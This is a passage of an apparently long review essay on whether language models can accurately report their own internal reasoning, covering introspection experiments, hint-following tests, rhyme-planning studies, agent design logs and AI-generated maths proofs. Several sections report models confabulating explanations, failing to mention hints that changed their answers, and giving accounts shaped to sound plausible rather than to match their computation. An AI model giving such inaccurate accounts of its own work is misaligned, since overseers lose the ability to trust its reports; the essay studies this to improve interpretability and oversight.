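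The researchers tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and had failed to report accurately when they trained all of them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more faithful. When they trained only later layers, the correlation between the weights it reported and the weights it used was about zero or negative, so the improvement didn't come simply from training fewer parameters. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model also stored preferences earlier when its reports were faithful. However, its reports either improved together with its choices or stayed poor, so the long delay may be specific to Qwen3.

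The researchers next compared choosing and reporting directly. For each new character, they trained one small adapter on top of the early checkpoint and another on top of the later one. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported faithfully. For each model, they estimated how much every component of the adapter contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. They then compared the two lists of estimates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists in the same proportions and 0 for unrelated ones.

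Suppose an adapter has three components that contribute 3, 1 and 0 to choosing. If they contribute 3, 0 and 1 to reporting, the similarity is 0.9, because both tasks rely mostly on the first component. If they contribute 0, 1 and 3 to reporting, the similarity is 0.1.

The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. In the faithful models, both tasks depended most on layer 38. In the unfaithful ones, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49.

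These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them with an intervention. They switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to restore the same share of the effect.

This is good evidence of grounding in the faithful group. If one stored preference drives both the choice and the report, changing it should change both. But every faithful model was built on the later checkpoint, so some other effect of longer training might have raised the similarity. Another comparison avoids this problem by using only the early checkpoint, which reported some of its 100 characters' preferences much better than others. Within that checkpoint, similarity correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded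 zero).

The scores of the two groups also overlap, so the method can't yet be used to tell whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives accurate reports through a process unconnected to its choices. An example would be an account of the brackets that gives the right order only because textbooks do.

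### Procedures with a hidden step

A set of weights is fairly simple to report. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) examines procedures that are closer to solving a problem. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to answer without visible reasoning on four tasks: sorting numbers into increasing order, looking up colours in tables, playing a small board game, and solving chess puzzles.

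The lookup task includes a step that is missing from the instructions. The prompt has one table that gives each Greek letter a number and another that gives each number a colour. The model sees two letters and has to output a colour. The hidden rule is to subtract the smaller letter's number from the larger and look up the colour of the result. Suppose alpha is 14 and delta is 5, and the second table lists 5 as brown, 9 as green, 14 as blue and 19 as red. The right answer is green, because 14 − 5 = 9. Adding the numbers would give red.

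The researchers generated new tables for every item, so memorizing colours wouldn't help, and tested accuracy on unfamiliar tables. A model that keeps getting such items right has almost certainly computed the difference in some form, so a true account of how it solved this item would mention 14, 5 and 9.

The researchers asked the model to justify an answer it had just given and, except for chess, asked it in a separate conversation to explain the rules. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the rules and graded the replies. The separate conversation is the harder test, because a model justifying its answer has both tables and the word "green" in its context. It could find the subtraction by trying a few operations, even with no access to how it reached the answer.

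The models got better at all four tasks, but they generally couldn't give a correct reason for their answers and made up wrong ones. The exception was sorting, where both models could state the rule, though not reliably, and sometimes claimed to sort the numbers alphabetically. They may have guessed even this rule, since increasing order is the first thing most people would suggest.

In one version of the lookup task, the hidden rule was to add the two numbers. After training, the models stated this rule correctly in a substantial fraction of trials, but the untrained models did so about as often when asked the same question. Suppose the rate was 40% before training and 41% after. An experimenter who saw only the 41% would think the model had learned to describe its procedure, when it was still making the same guess.

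The rules of the board game, Hot Square Capture, are harder to guess because the researchers invented it. Two pieces move one square at a time on a four-by-four board, and a piece can capture the other only when it moves from one of the "hot" squares, which form a checkerboard pattern. The models learned to play but described rules that don't exist, for example that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot.

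The researchers expected visible reasoning to help. They trained both models on the game again, letting them write freely before each move and rewarding good moves. The models learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or hard to read, and they still couldn't explain their moves. Gpt-oss-20b continued to write that it didn't know the rules. Letting the models write while they solved the problem therefore didn't guarantee a usable account of the solution.

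### How much the failures prove

In the game, too, knowing the rule is not quite the same as knowing the model's procedure. The game has only 480 positions for which the researchers worked out the best move. A model could play well by memorizing a good move for each one, and then it would have no rule about hot squares to report. The lookup task is better evidence because its tables keep changing.

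In the discussion of *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, one reader objected that the models were small and suspected that reasoning models would do much better. Gpt-oss-20b is in fact a reasoning model, but the objection about size is serious. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters couldn't report even five weights, and the one with 14 billion could do so only when the researchers restricted which layers they trained. If an 8-billion-parameter model fails to report a subtraction, the failure may therefore be due mostly to its size.

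The training was also very narrow. Models that could sort a list often did noticeably worse at slight variations, such as inserting a new number into a sorted list. They seem to have learned a response to one kind of prompt, and a question worded differently may not have triggered it. The researchers kept the training narrow on purpose, so that the models wouldn't learn the rules in general terms, but a model that learned a task more broadly might also describe it better.

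The chess results are also hard to interpret because long training on bare moves made the models worse at writing coherent explanations of any kind. They tended to answer questions about chess with another move, and models trained without ordinary question-and-answer examples lost the ability to justify a move altogether. Such a model may fail to explain a move because it can no longer talk about chess. Asking it how a knight moves, before and after training, would be a useful control. If it could answer only before training, we can't infer from its failure to explain its own moves whether it has access to its reasoning.

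The study is good evidence that a model can learn to carry out a procedure without learning to describe it. It is much weaker evidence about larger current models, which learn tasks in many forms and routinely generate text about them.

### Training models to describe their own computations

If models don't describe their procedures well by default, developers could train them to. That requires correct descriptions to train on, which are easy to get when the experimenter chose the weights and hard to get otherwise. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) get them from experiments on the model's internals and inputs.

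For one set of questions, the researchers gave the model "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the output changed from "France" to "Italy". Each training question describes the swap, including the activations themselves, and the answer is what happened. For another set, they took a multiple-choice question containing the words "Hint: A", deleted the hint, and recorded whether the model's answer changed, and to what. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer these questions about its original version, and trained another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer them about Qwen.

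| Question about Qwen3-8B | Qwen, untrained | Llama, trained | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would it answer if these activations were replaced? | 5.0% | 54.1% | 64.0% |
| What would it answer without the hint? | 8.9% | 58.1% | 83.4% |

The percentages count only answers that are entirely right, including the new output if there is one. Before training, Qwen said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, when it would have in about half. This matches the hint tests, in which models often didn't mention hints they had followed. Training corrected most of this underreporting in Qwen.

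After training on the same questions, Qwen also explained itself better than Llama explained it, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. The results on their third set of questions complicate this interpretation. In that set, a model had to describe which inputs activate a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B. The trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70, but the earlier, closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77. A much larger Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to those of the model being explained, which a closely related model can also have.

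The answers used for training can be wrong. For the feature questions, they come from automatic descriptions of the text that activates each feature. The researchers examined 100 cases in which the trained model had scored zero. They attributed about 44% of them to poor descriptions in the answer key, and a smaller share to clear mistakes by the model.

Li and colleagues also kept the explained model fixed, so the trained Qwen was describing an earlier version of itself. Li had identified this as an open problem, because training a model to explain its behaviour can change that behaviour and make the explanations it learns out of date. A model that merely memorized those explanations would still describe its earlier version well.

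In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) turned this problem into a test. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it. It is trained to say that without the hint, "my answer would change to B". During training its behaviour shifts a little, and it now answers B in both cases. If it has only imitated its training data, it will still claim that its answer would change, but if its explanation depends on its current behaviour, it should say that its answer would stay the same, which contradicts its training example.

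When the old and new behaviour led to different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for judgements of people in Reddit stories, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. To get this result, the researchers had to add a penalty that kept the model's behaviour close to the original while it learned to explain. Without the penalty, the explanations described the old behaviour better than the new.

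Interventions on activations supported this. When the researchers copied activations from one prompt to another, the effects on the model's answer and on its explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. So training can produce reports grounded in the process they describe, at least when they are about whether one piece of the input changed the answer. Guo and colleagues don't claim that such models have access to everything they compute.

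In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. In one case, a misleading statement in a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models predicted that the statement would make no difference, so even large recent models can fail at simple questions of this kind.

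Zeng and colleagues measure a model's skill at predicting its own behavior by subtracting the score of a rule that ignores the particular question from the model's score, so easy guesses earn no credit. If an edit changes a model's answer in only 5% of cases, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time but has a skill of zero. Training raised this skill in three families of open models, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. But in comparisons across models, the gains didn't consistently look like privileged access. A model can also get better at predicting itself by learning how language models in general react to misleading statements.

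### Learning to sound right

All these methods compare the explanation with something the model did. For a long chain of reasoning, there is often nothing to compare the explanation with, and a trainer may have to reward explanations that a judge likes. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* proposes a compromise for chess, in which a judge would check the model's claims about the board, such as whether a move attacks the queen, and reward explanations that get these right. The paper acknowledges that training on such a substitute could teach "what we think verbalization looks like".

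Haiku's account of 36 + 59 shows how that could happen. A judge who checked only its arithmetic would give it full marks, and further training with that judge would make Haiku even more likely to give the schoolbook account. In chess, a judge can confirm that a move attacks the queen but not that the model chose it for that reason. The proposal therefore includes a final check on different tasks where the right answer is known. If training only improved the style of the explanations, scores on those tasks shouldn't rise.

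*Self-CTRL* (2026) scores an explanation by how well an outside judge can use it to predict the model's behaviour. If a model refuses every request containing the word "bomb" and no others, an accurate statement of that policy would score well, even though the policy is foolish. Style alone adds little to the score. But as the prediction tests showed, an explanation can predict behaviour well without being grounded.

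Li suggests the reverse, training models to behave as their explanations say they do, which might make them more predictable. An account could then be accurate because the model had been changed to fit it. Suppose the bracket model always claimed to settle the shape first, and developers trained it until it always did. Its account would become true, but would give no information about how the model designed brackets before that training.

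Li and colleagues themselves recommend checking trained explanations with other methods when much depends on them. A model that explains itself well in most cases may be more dangerous to rely on than one that obviously can't, because people will stop checking its explanations.

### Why a few weights are easier to report than a series of steps

The successes and failures come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable. Nobody in these studies trained one large model on both kinds of task and asked it about each. Still, there are several reasons to expect weights to be easier.

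A preference weight, such as Macbeth's dislike of large condos, stays the same for every choice, so training stores it in the model, and the model can retrieve it when asked in a new conversation. In the lookup task, the rule is just as permanent, but the 14, the 5 and the 9 exist only while the model works on that item. To report them afterwards, the model has to recover what remains of them in its activations or work them out again.

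The question about weights also names the five attributes and the scale, so the model only has to fill in five numbers. A question such as "How did you get green?" instead leaves the model to decide how many steps there were, what to call them and what order they came in. Some steps, such as Haiku's combination of a rough size with a final digit, have no convenient name.

Scoring by correlation is also more lenient than scoring a sequence of steps. A model that gets most of the signs right but the sizes wrong will still show a positive correlation, while a single wrong step can make a whole sequence count as wrong. If a model has an 80% chance of reporting each of five steps correctly, and the errors are independent, it will get all five right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), even if it never confuses their order.

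One reader of *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* suggested another reason. A model may learn a preference as a trait of the character it plays, and its training text is full of people who describe their traits. Someone who keeps choosing risky bets probably says they like risk. No familiar kind of person turns Greek letters into numbers and subtracts them, so the model may learn to do that as a habit it can't describe. Nobody has tested this idea, but it fits the results.

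It would be fairer to train one large model on both tasks and ask about them in the same format. For the lookup task, the researchers could offer a shuffled list of operations and check how often the model picks subtraction before and after training. If it did as well as it does with weights, the difficulty would be in composing the description. If it picked subtraction no more often than before, the model would seem to lack access to that step.

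For now, the engineer has better grounds for asking the model how much low weight mattered compared with stiffness than for asking which of the two it decided first. Even the answer about weight needs checking, because the models in these studies gave only rough answers until researchers trained them on correct ones.

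## Finding out whether a problem was broken down top-down or bottom-up

The account of the bracket begins "I settled the overall shape first", which is a claim to have worked top-down. The order of the answer is a poor check on that claim. A model can pick a 12 mm tube in its visible reasoning, fit everything else around it, and still open its answer with the heading "Overall shape: two arms".

Whether work is top-down or bottom-up depends on which decisions constrain which others. A bracket's shape constrains the choice of tube if a different shape would have led to a different tube. Work is top-down when the constraints run mostly from the whole to the parts, and bottom-up when they run mostly the other way, as when a designer has a drawer full of 12 mm tubes and shapes the bracket to suit them. In mixed work, they run both ways. For instance, the shape might rule out thick tubes, and the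 thin tube might then bend too much, so the designer has to shorten the bracket's arms.

The order in which a model made its decisions only partly shows whether it worked top-down or bottom-up. A decision can't constrain another that is already final, so the order rules out some constraints. But an earlier decision doesn't always constrain a later one. If the model settled on the shape before the tube but would have picked the same tube for any shape, the shape didn't constrain the choice of tube.

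### How people design software

Software designers also work at several levels. *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (Jackson, Cha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three: the architecture of the whole system, its components and how they interact, and the inside of each component. It notes that designers often move between them. In the study, 18 pairs of software professionals had up to 90 minutes to design an app that helps students find bicycle parking on a campus, and they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-3.5.

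All the pairs split the task into smaller ones, each meant to produce one piece of the design, such as a high-level architecture or a data model. This looks top-down, but five pairs then separated for part of the session to work on different pieces. In one of them, one partner worked on the object model (the kinds of thing the app keeps track of) while the other continued with the rest of the design, and they had to negotiate to make the pieces fit. By then, a choice one partner had made about a part could limit the whole design.

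Jackson and colleagues could see this because they had recordings of the sessions, the chatbot's logs, the design documents and an interview with each pair afterwards. A pair who said only "We did the architecture, then the data model" would have listed their tasks correctly but left out the negotiation. Unless the engineer also looks at how the work unfolded, she is like a researcher who has only the interview.

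### Where the order can be observed

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling software tools and reading their results. It leaves a log of its actions, and the revisions are especially useful. If the agent changes the tube and then redraws the outline to make room for it, the tube probably constrained the outline. But the log records when the agent acted, which may be later than when it decided.

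Visible reasoning fills some of the gaps between actions and may include options the model dropped. But its steps appear in the order the model wrote them, which may just reflect how textbooks present solutions rather than how the model broke the problem down.

A decision can also take effect inside the forward passes before any text expresses it, as "Texas" did when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the activations already represented 12 mm tubes when the model wrote "two arms", bottom-up work would look top-down in both the log and the reasoning, and only evidence from inside the model could correct this.

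The order of a model's decisions mainly follows the order of its text, rather than going from the whole in the early layers to the parts in the late ones. The model runs through all its layers for every token, whether the token belongs to a sentence about the outline or one about a screw. The order of two decisions, such as "two arms" and "3 mm walls", is therefore mainly a matter of where they appear in the text, for example at positions 400 and 700.

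*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a model had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The Jacobian lens, which reads activations as words, was applied to a single pass partway through the word "crookedly". Early layers showed the kind of task ("arithmetic" and "math"), later ones the intermediate result ("nine"), and still later ones the full result ("seven"). The final layers showed the next piece of "crookedly", which had nothing to do with the calculation. This sequence fits neither a top-down nor a bottom-up reading of the layers.

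### A rhyme chosen before the line

The most direct internal evidence about the order of decisions comes from rhyming couplets. The second line has to end in a rhyme, and the words before it have to lead there. A model could choose the last word first and write towards it, or write the line word by word and look for a rhyme when it reaches the end. The first approach is top-down in that the rest of the line has to fit the last word, though a last word isn't an overall structure.

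Lindsey and colleagues, who traced Haiku's answer about Dallas, also gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected to find that Haiku had improvised.

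When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line also no longer made a comparison using "like a", so the planned word had affected the words before it too. Intervening on these features at other positions had no effect.

In a further test on 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line that ended in "gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed them in the rest, or Haiku may not always plan.

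A second method gives a similar result for a newer model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied their autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences, to the same couplet. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the descriptions showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description at the line break, and used the edit to alter the model's activations, as in the game about even numbers. According to besthub.dev's technical summary, *How Anthropic’s Natural Language Autoencoders Open the LLM Black Box*, the line then ended in "ferocious mouse".

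The edit changed the poem's subject as well as the planned word, and a line about cheese might end with "mouse" even if the model had planned nothing. Changing only "rabbit" to "habit" would test for planning more specifically, since both words rhyme with "grab it".

The description alone would be much weaker evidence than the edit. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested such a system after it had first learned from implausible statements about a model's thoughts. Of the statements the system then produced, 99.3% were implausible, yet it rebuilt the activations almost as accurately as a system that had started from plausible ones.

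### The same couplet without a plan

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes and makes sense, but they found no sign that it had planned "habit".

A feature counted as planning only if it passed two tests. First, it had to promote a later word, such as "habit", while the model was still choosing an earlier one. Second, suppressing it at that point had to change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the output. No feature in Gemma's line passed both tests. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab".

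Gemma did plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Gemma's code picked out with "x[1]" (the count starts at zero). Eight tokens before Gemma wrote the "1", when it was about to write a comma, a feature was already promoting "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never wrote the "1", and the code failed its test. In another task, suppressing a feature for a later "2" made the model replace a correct formula with a recursive program that failed.

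Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning the "1". The experiment shows only that one feature affected both, which is a slightly weaker claim. That feature might represent something like "this sort needs an extra instruction", and might lead to both the comma and the "1".

Across the 60 programming tasks analysed, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. Some cases remained undecided. When the later word already appeared in the prompt, for example, the model might have been attending to the prompt rather than planning. The same problem would often arise with the bracket. If the engineer's brief mentions arms, an early representation of "arms" doesn't show that the model had planned any.

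### Do larger models plan more?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word caused it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write words that prepare for it (backward planning). They point out that predicting a later word from the activations isn't enough to show planning. A program that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead, but it doesn't need a plan.

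The simplest task requires a model to plan only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", the model must first write "an". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and features for words like "accountant" were active before it did so. Switching those features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had failed made it more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a", probably because the models write "a" by default and don't need to plan for it.

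A model can choose the wrong article even when it has worked out the answer. In a similar task about dogs leaving a group, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained but didn't use that number in time to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

When writing couplets, however, the larger models showed evidence of forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested the models on 985 first lines, and the largest produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

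To test for backward planning, they compared the lines the models wrote with and without this change. They removed the last word of each line and had the model complete it while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the altered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from it than from the original. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both, so the change had altered the words before the rhyme without making them lead to it any better.

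The traces suggest how a model can rhyme without planning the whole line. Toward the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" directed attention back to the end of the first line and retrieved its rhyme. In a minority of couplets, the larger models represented a particular word slightly earlier and prepared a short phrase for it, such as "in the night", so they planned a few words ahead but not a whole line.

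Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and claim that planning is universal, even in the smallest. Their definition also has a forward and a backward part, but their tests are simpler. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they take the average activations for first lines that end in each sound:

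steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models rhymed without it.

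The test for backward planning removes the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then has the model finish what remains. If the remaining words were leading up to the rhyme, the model should produce that rhyme again more often than chance, and all the models tested did.

These results don't contradict Hanna and Ameisen's as much as they seem to. A model that selects "night" only when it writes "in the" will pass this completion test, because "in the" makes "night" more likely. The test shows that the words before the rhyme made it more likely, but not that the model had selected the rhyme at the start of the line. Part of the effect may also have a simpler explanation. First lines that end in words like "night" may often be about darkness, and a second line on the same subject will suit "night" even without a plan.

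### Where the rhyme is stored

If a model carries a plan forward from the line break, changing the activations there should change the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They say a position has a "planning-compatible representation" if a simple classifier can predict the coming rhyme word much better from its activations than from those at other positions, but they call it a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its activations with those from a different couplet redirects the rhyme.

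In all three model families, the classifiers recovered more information about the rhyme from the line break in larger models. But when the researchers replaced the activations at the line break in every layer, the ending switched to the new rhyme in 67% of runs for Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7% for each of the other 13 models. Except for the very small ones, those other models did change their rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line. In one example, the first line ended in "fright", the replacement activations came from a line ending in "fear", and the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear".

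So most of the models probably attended back to the first line when they needed a rhyme, even though the line break held information about the rhyme. The line break may hold that information only because it attends to the word before it. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads accounted for most of this transfer. Replacing what they carried reproduced about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. These estimates come from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large.

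Ma and Rui's test is about where the model stores the rhyme. Gemma-3-27B could pass by carrying the sound "-ear" to the end of the line and choosing a word there, even if the words in between didn't lead up to it. The four studies therefore use "planning" to mean somewhat different things.

| Study | What counts as planning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | An early feature promotes a later word; suppressing it changes the next word and one in between, and removes the later word | Gemma-2-2B improvises the carrot couplet and sometimes plans in code |
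| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of a later word causes that word and the preparation for it | Clear for "an accountant" in the largest model; little preparation in couplets |
| Maar and colleagues | Early activations affect the later rhyme, and the words in between make it more likely | Present in all 23 models |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing the activations at a position redirects the rhyme | The line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |

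We can't tell from a model's size whether it uses the line break, either. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B but doesn't use it, while Haiku does. A model's planning can also depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, using artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text. They compressed activations into a small set of codes and measured the mutual information between codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Two codes that each take one of two values equally often share one bit if they always match and none if they are unrelated.

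The activations before the first output token contained information about later tokens when a task required looking further ahead, but mostly about the next token when only local grammar mattered. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they didn't use. The researchers don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Their method also averages over many inputs, so it couldn't show how a model designed one bracket.

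Coherent output is weak evidence of a plan. A model could write "CEO" without planning the whole acronym, by copying the first letter of "Chief", then of "Executive", then of "Officer". Because each letter would be copied independently, changing "Executive" to "Financial" would change only the middle letter, whereas suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before it.

None of these rhyme studies asked a model how it had written its line and then checked the answer. Nobody seems to have compared a model's claim to have worked top-down or bottom-up with a trace of its internals. The closest case is Haiku's account of the steps it took to add 36 and 59. A bracket is also a much larger problem than a line of verse, so for now the engineer has to rely mainly on the log.

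### Coding a design log

Suppose an agent designed the bracket in 12 logged steps. The engineer labels each step as a decision about the system (the whole bracket), a subsystem (such as the arms) or a part (such as a screw).

| Step | Action in the log | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sketches an outline with two arms | System |
| 2 | Picks a 12 mm tube from a supplier's list | Part |
| 3 | Places the arms 30 mm apart | Subsystem |
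| 4 | Makes the tube walls 3 mm thick | Part |
| 5 | Chooses a clamp for the camera | Subsystem |
| 6 | Chooses screws for the clamp | Part |
| 7 | Decides to reuse the drone's four bolts | Part |
| 8 | Designs a mounting plate around the bolts | Subsystem |
| 9 | Widens the outline to fit the plate | System |
| 10 | Moves the arms to 40 mm apart | Subsystem |
| 11 | Reduces the tube walls to 2 mm | Part |
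| 12 | Puts a lattice inside the tubes | Part |

She then pairs each decision with its parent, the decision one level up that it belongs to. The outline is the parent of the arm layout, the clamp and the plate. The arm layout is the parent of the tube, its walls and the lattice. The clamp is the parent of its screws, and the plate is the parent of the bolts. That makes eight pairs. Steps 9, 10 and 11 add none because they revise earlier decisions. Ideally, two people who haven't seen the model's account would do this coding, since the account could influence which decisions they treat as parents.

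In six of the eight pairs, the agent first decided on the parent before it first decided on the child. In the other two, it picked the tube before laying out the arms and the bolts before the plate. This is only weak evidence of a top-down habit, because if either order were equally likely in each pair, six or more of the eight would be parent-first about 14% of the time.

If we account for revisions by dating each decision to when it reached its final form, the parent came first in only four pairs, or 50%. The agent widened the outline after the clamp and the plate were final, so the final outline had to accommodate them. The work started out mostly top-down and became mixed.

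Suppose the model's explanation is, "I settled the outline first, then laid out the arms, clamp and mounting plate, and chose the individual parts last." This account puts the parent first in all eight pairs, so it matches the log on six pairs when the engineer counts first decisions and on four when she counts final ones.

Someone who had never seen the log and assumed that all design runs from whole to part would also score six out of eight. Only pairs in which the part came first can distinguish the model's account from that guess. In the first count, those pairs are the tube and the bolts, and the account is wrong about both. If the model had written "I picked the tube before I placed the arms", that would be better evidence that it had used its record of the work.

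The log still doesn't prove that the tube constrained the arm layout. To find out, the engineer copies the session as it stood after step 1 and lets the agent continue 20 times with the supplier's original list and 20 times with a list whose thinnest tube is 20 mm. Changing the list is safer than editing the agent's choice, because the agent might notice that edit. If the agent places the arms 30 mm apart in 16 of the first 20 runs but only 3 of the second 20, the available tubes clearly affected the layout.

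She can test the opposite direction by fixing the arms 50 mm apart before the agent picks a tube. If it chooses the 12 mm tube in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 18 of 20 when it is free to place the arms, the layout had little effect on the choice of tube. In that case, the part constrained the subsystem, contrary to the account. The reruns show how the agent tends to work on this brief, but the original run could have been an exception.

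The engineer can use the same copies to test whether the account depends on the order of the work. She withholds the supplier's list from half of them until they have placed the arms, and makes the other half pick a tube first. She then asks each copy how it proceeded. If all the accounts put the arms first, they don't depend on the order the agent followed, even though the agent could have read that order in its own log.

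## Checking how a system arrived at a novel design

The model ends its account of the bracket with a claim about origin: "I based the lattice on bird bones." Suppose the engineer has loaded the bracket on her test bench and found that the lattice does stop the arms from buckling. She now knows why the lattice works, but not how the model found it or where the idea came from. The model may have tried foam first or written "lattice" straight away. The idea could have come from bird bones, a phrase in her own brief or a drone catalogue in the training data.

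The explanation "The lattice is light and stiff, like the inside of a bird's bone" combines a reason that an engineer can test on the bench with a comparison that she can't, though it can seem to answer everything at once. Philosophers of science make a similar distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it, which means showing that it holds up.

### Proofs that come with little history

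Mathematics shows the difference most clearly, because a proof can settle whether a result is true. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results. Many have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

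A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that such a proof doesn't establish that the result is new or important. The proof also doesn't show how the model found the result. Some families contain alternative proofs of the same result. These can all be valid even if the model first reached the result by only one of them, or by a route that isn't among them.

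The checking is also incomplete. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026).

There is much less evidence about how the model found its results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI published the internal reasoning for only ten of them, and the Free Press Journal describes the published material as abridged summaries. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people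 should treat such claims as unverified until they can replicate the results with the model.

Checking an explanation of the model's successes also requires data on its failures. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and reported 372, or about 9%, but it hasn't released data on the rest. The summaries might show that the model usually succeeded by trying to disprove what experts believed, but that would be a poor explanation of its success if it had tried the same thing just as often on the other 91%.

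OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller release from August 2026, reports that a model generated the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. OpenAI also released a model's "narration of its thinking process" for each result. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, describes the narration as a reconstruction based on unpublished reasoning traces. The model that wrote it therefore had better evidence than someone who reads only the finished proof, but outsiders can't check where the narration departs from the traces.

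In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* quotes an email in which Cal Newport explains that mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript and rewrote it as a shorter proof. Thomas Bloom, an outside mathematician who read the full transcript, noted that most people who had worked on the conjecture believed it was true. The model kept extending known techniques to look for evidence that it was false. The rewritten proof shows the counterexample but not the search that led to it.

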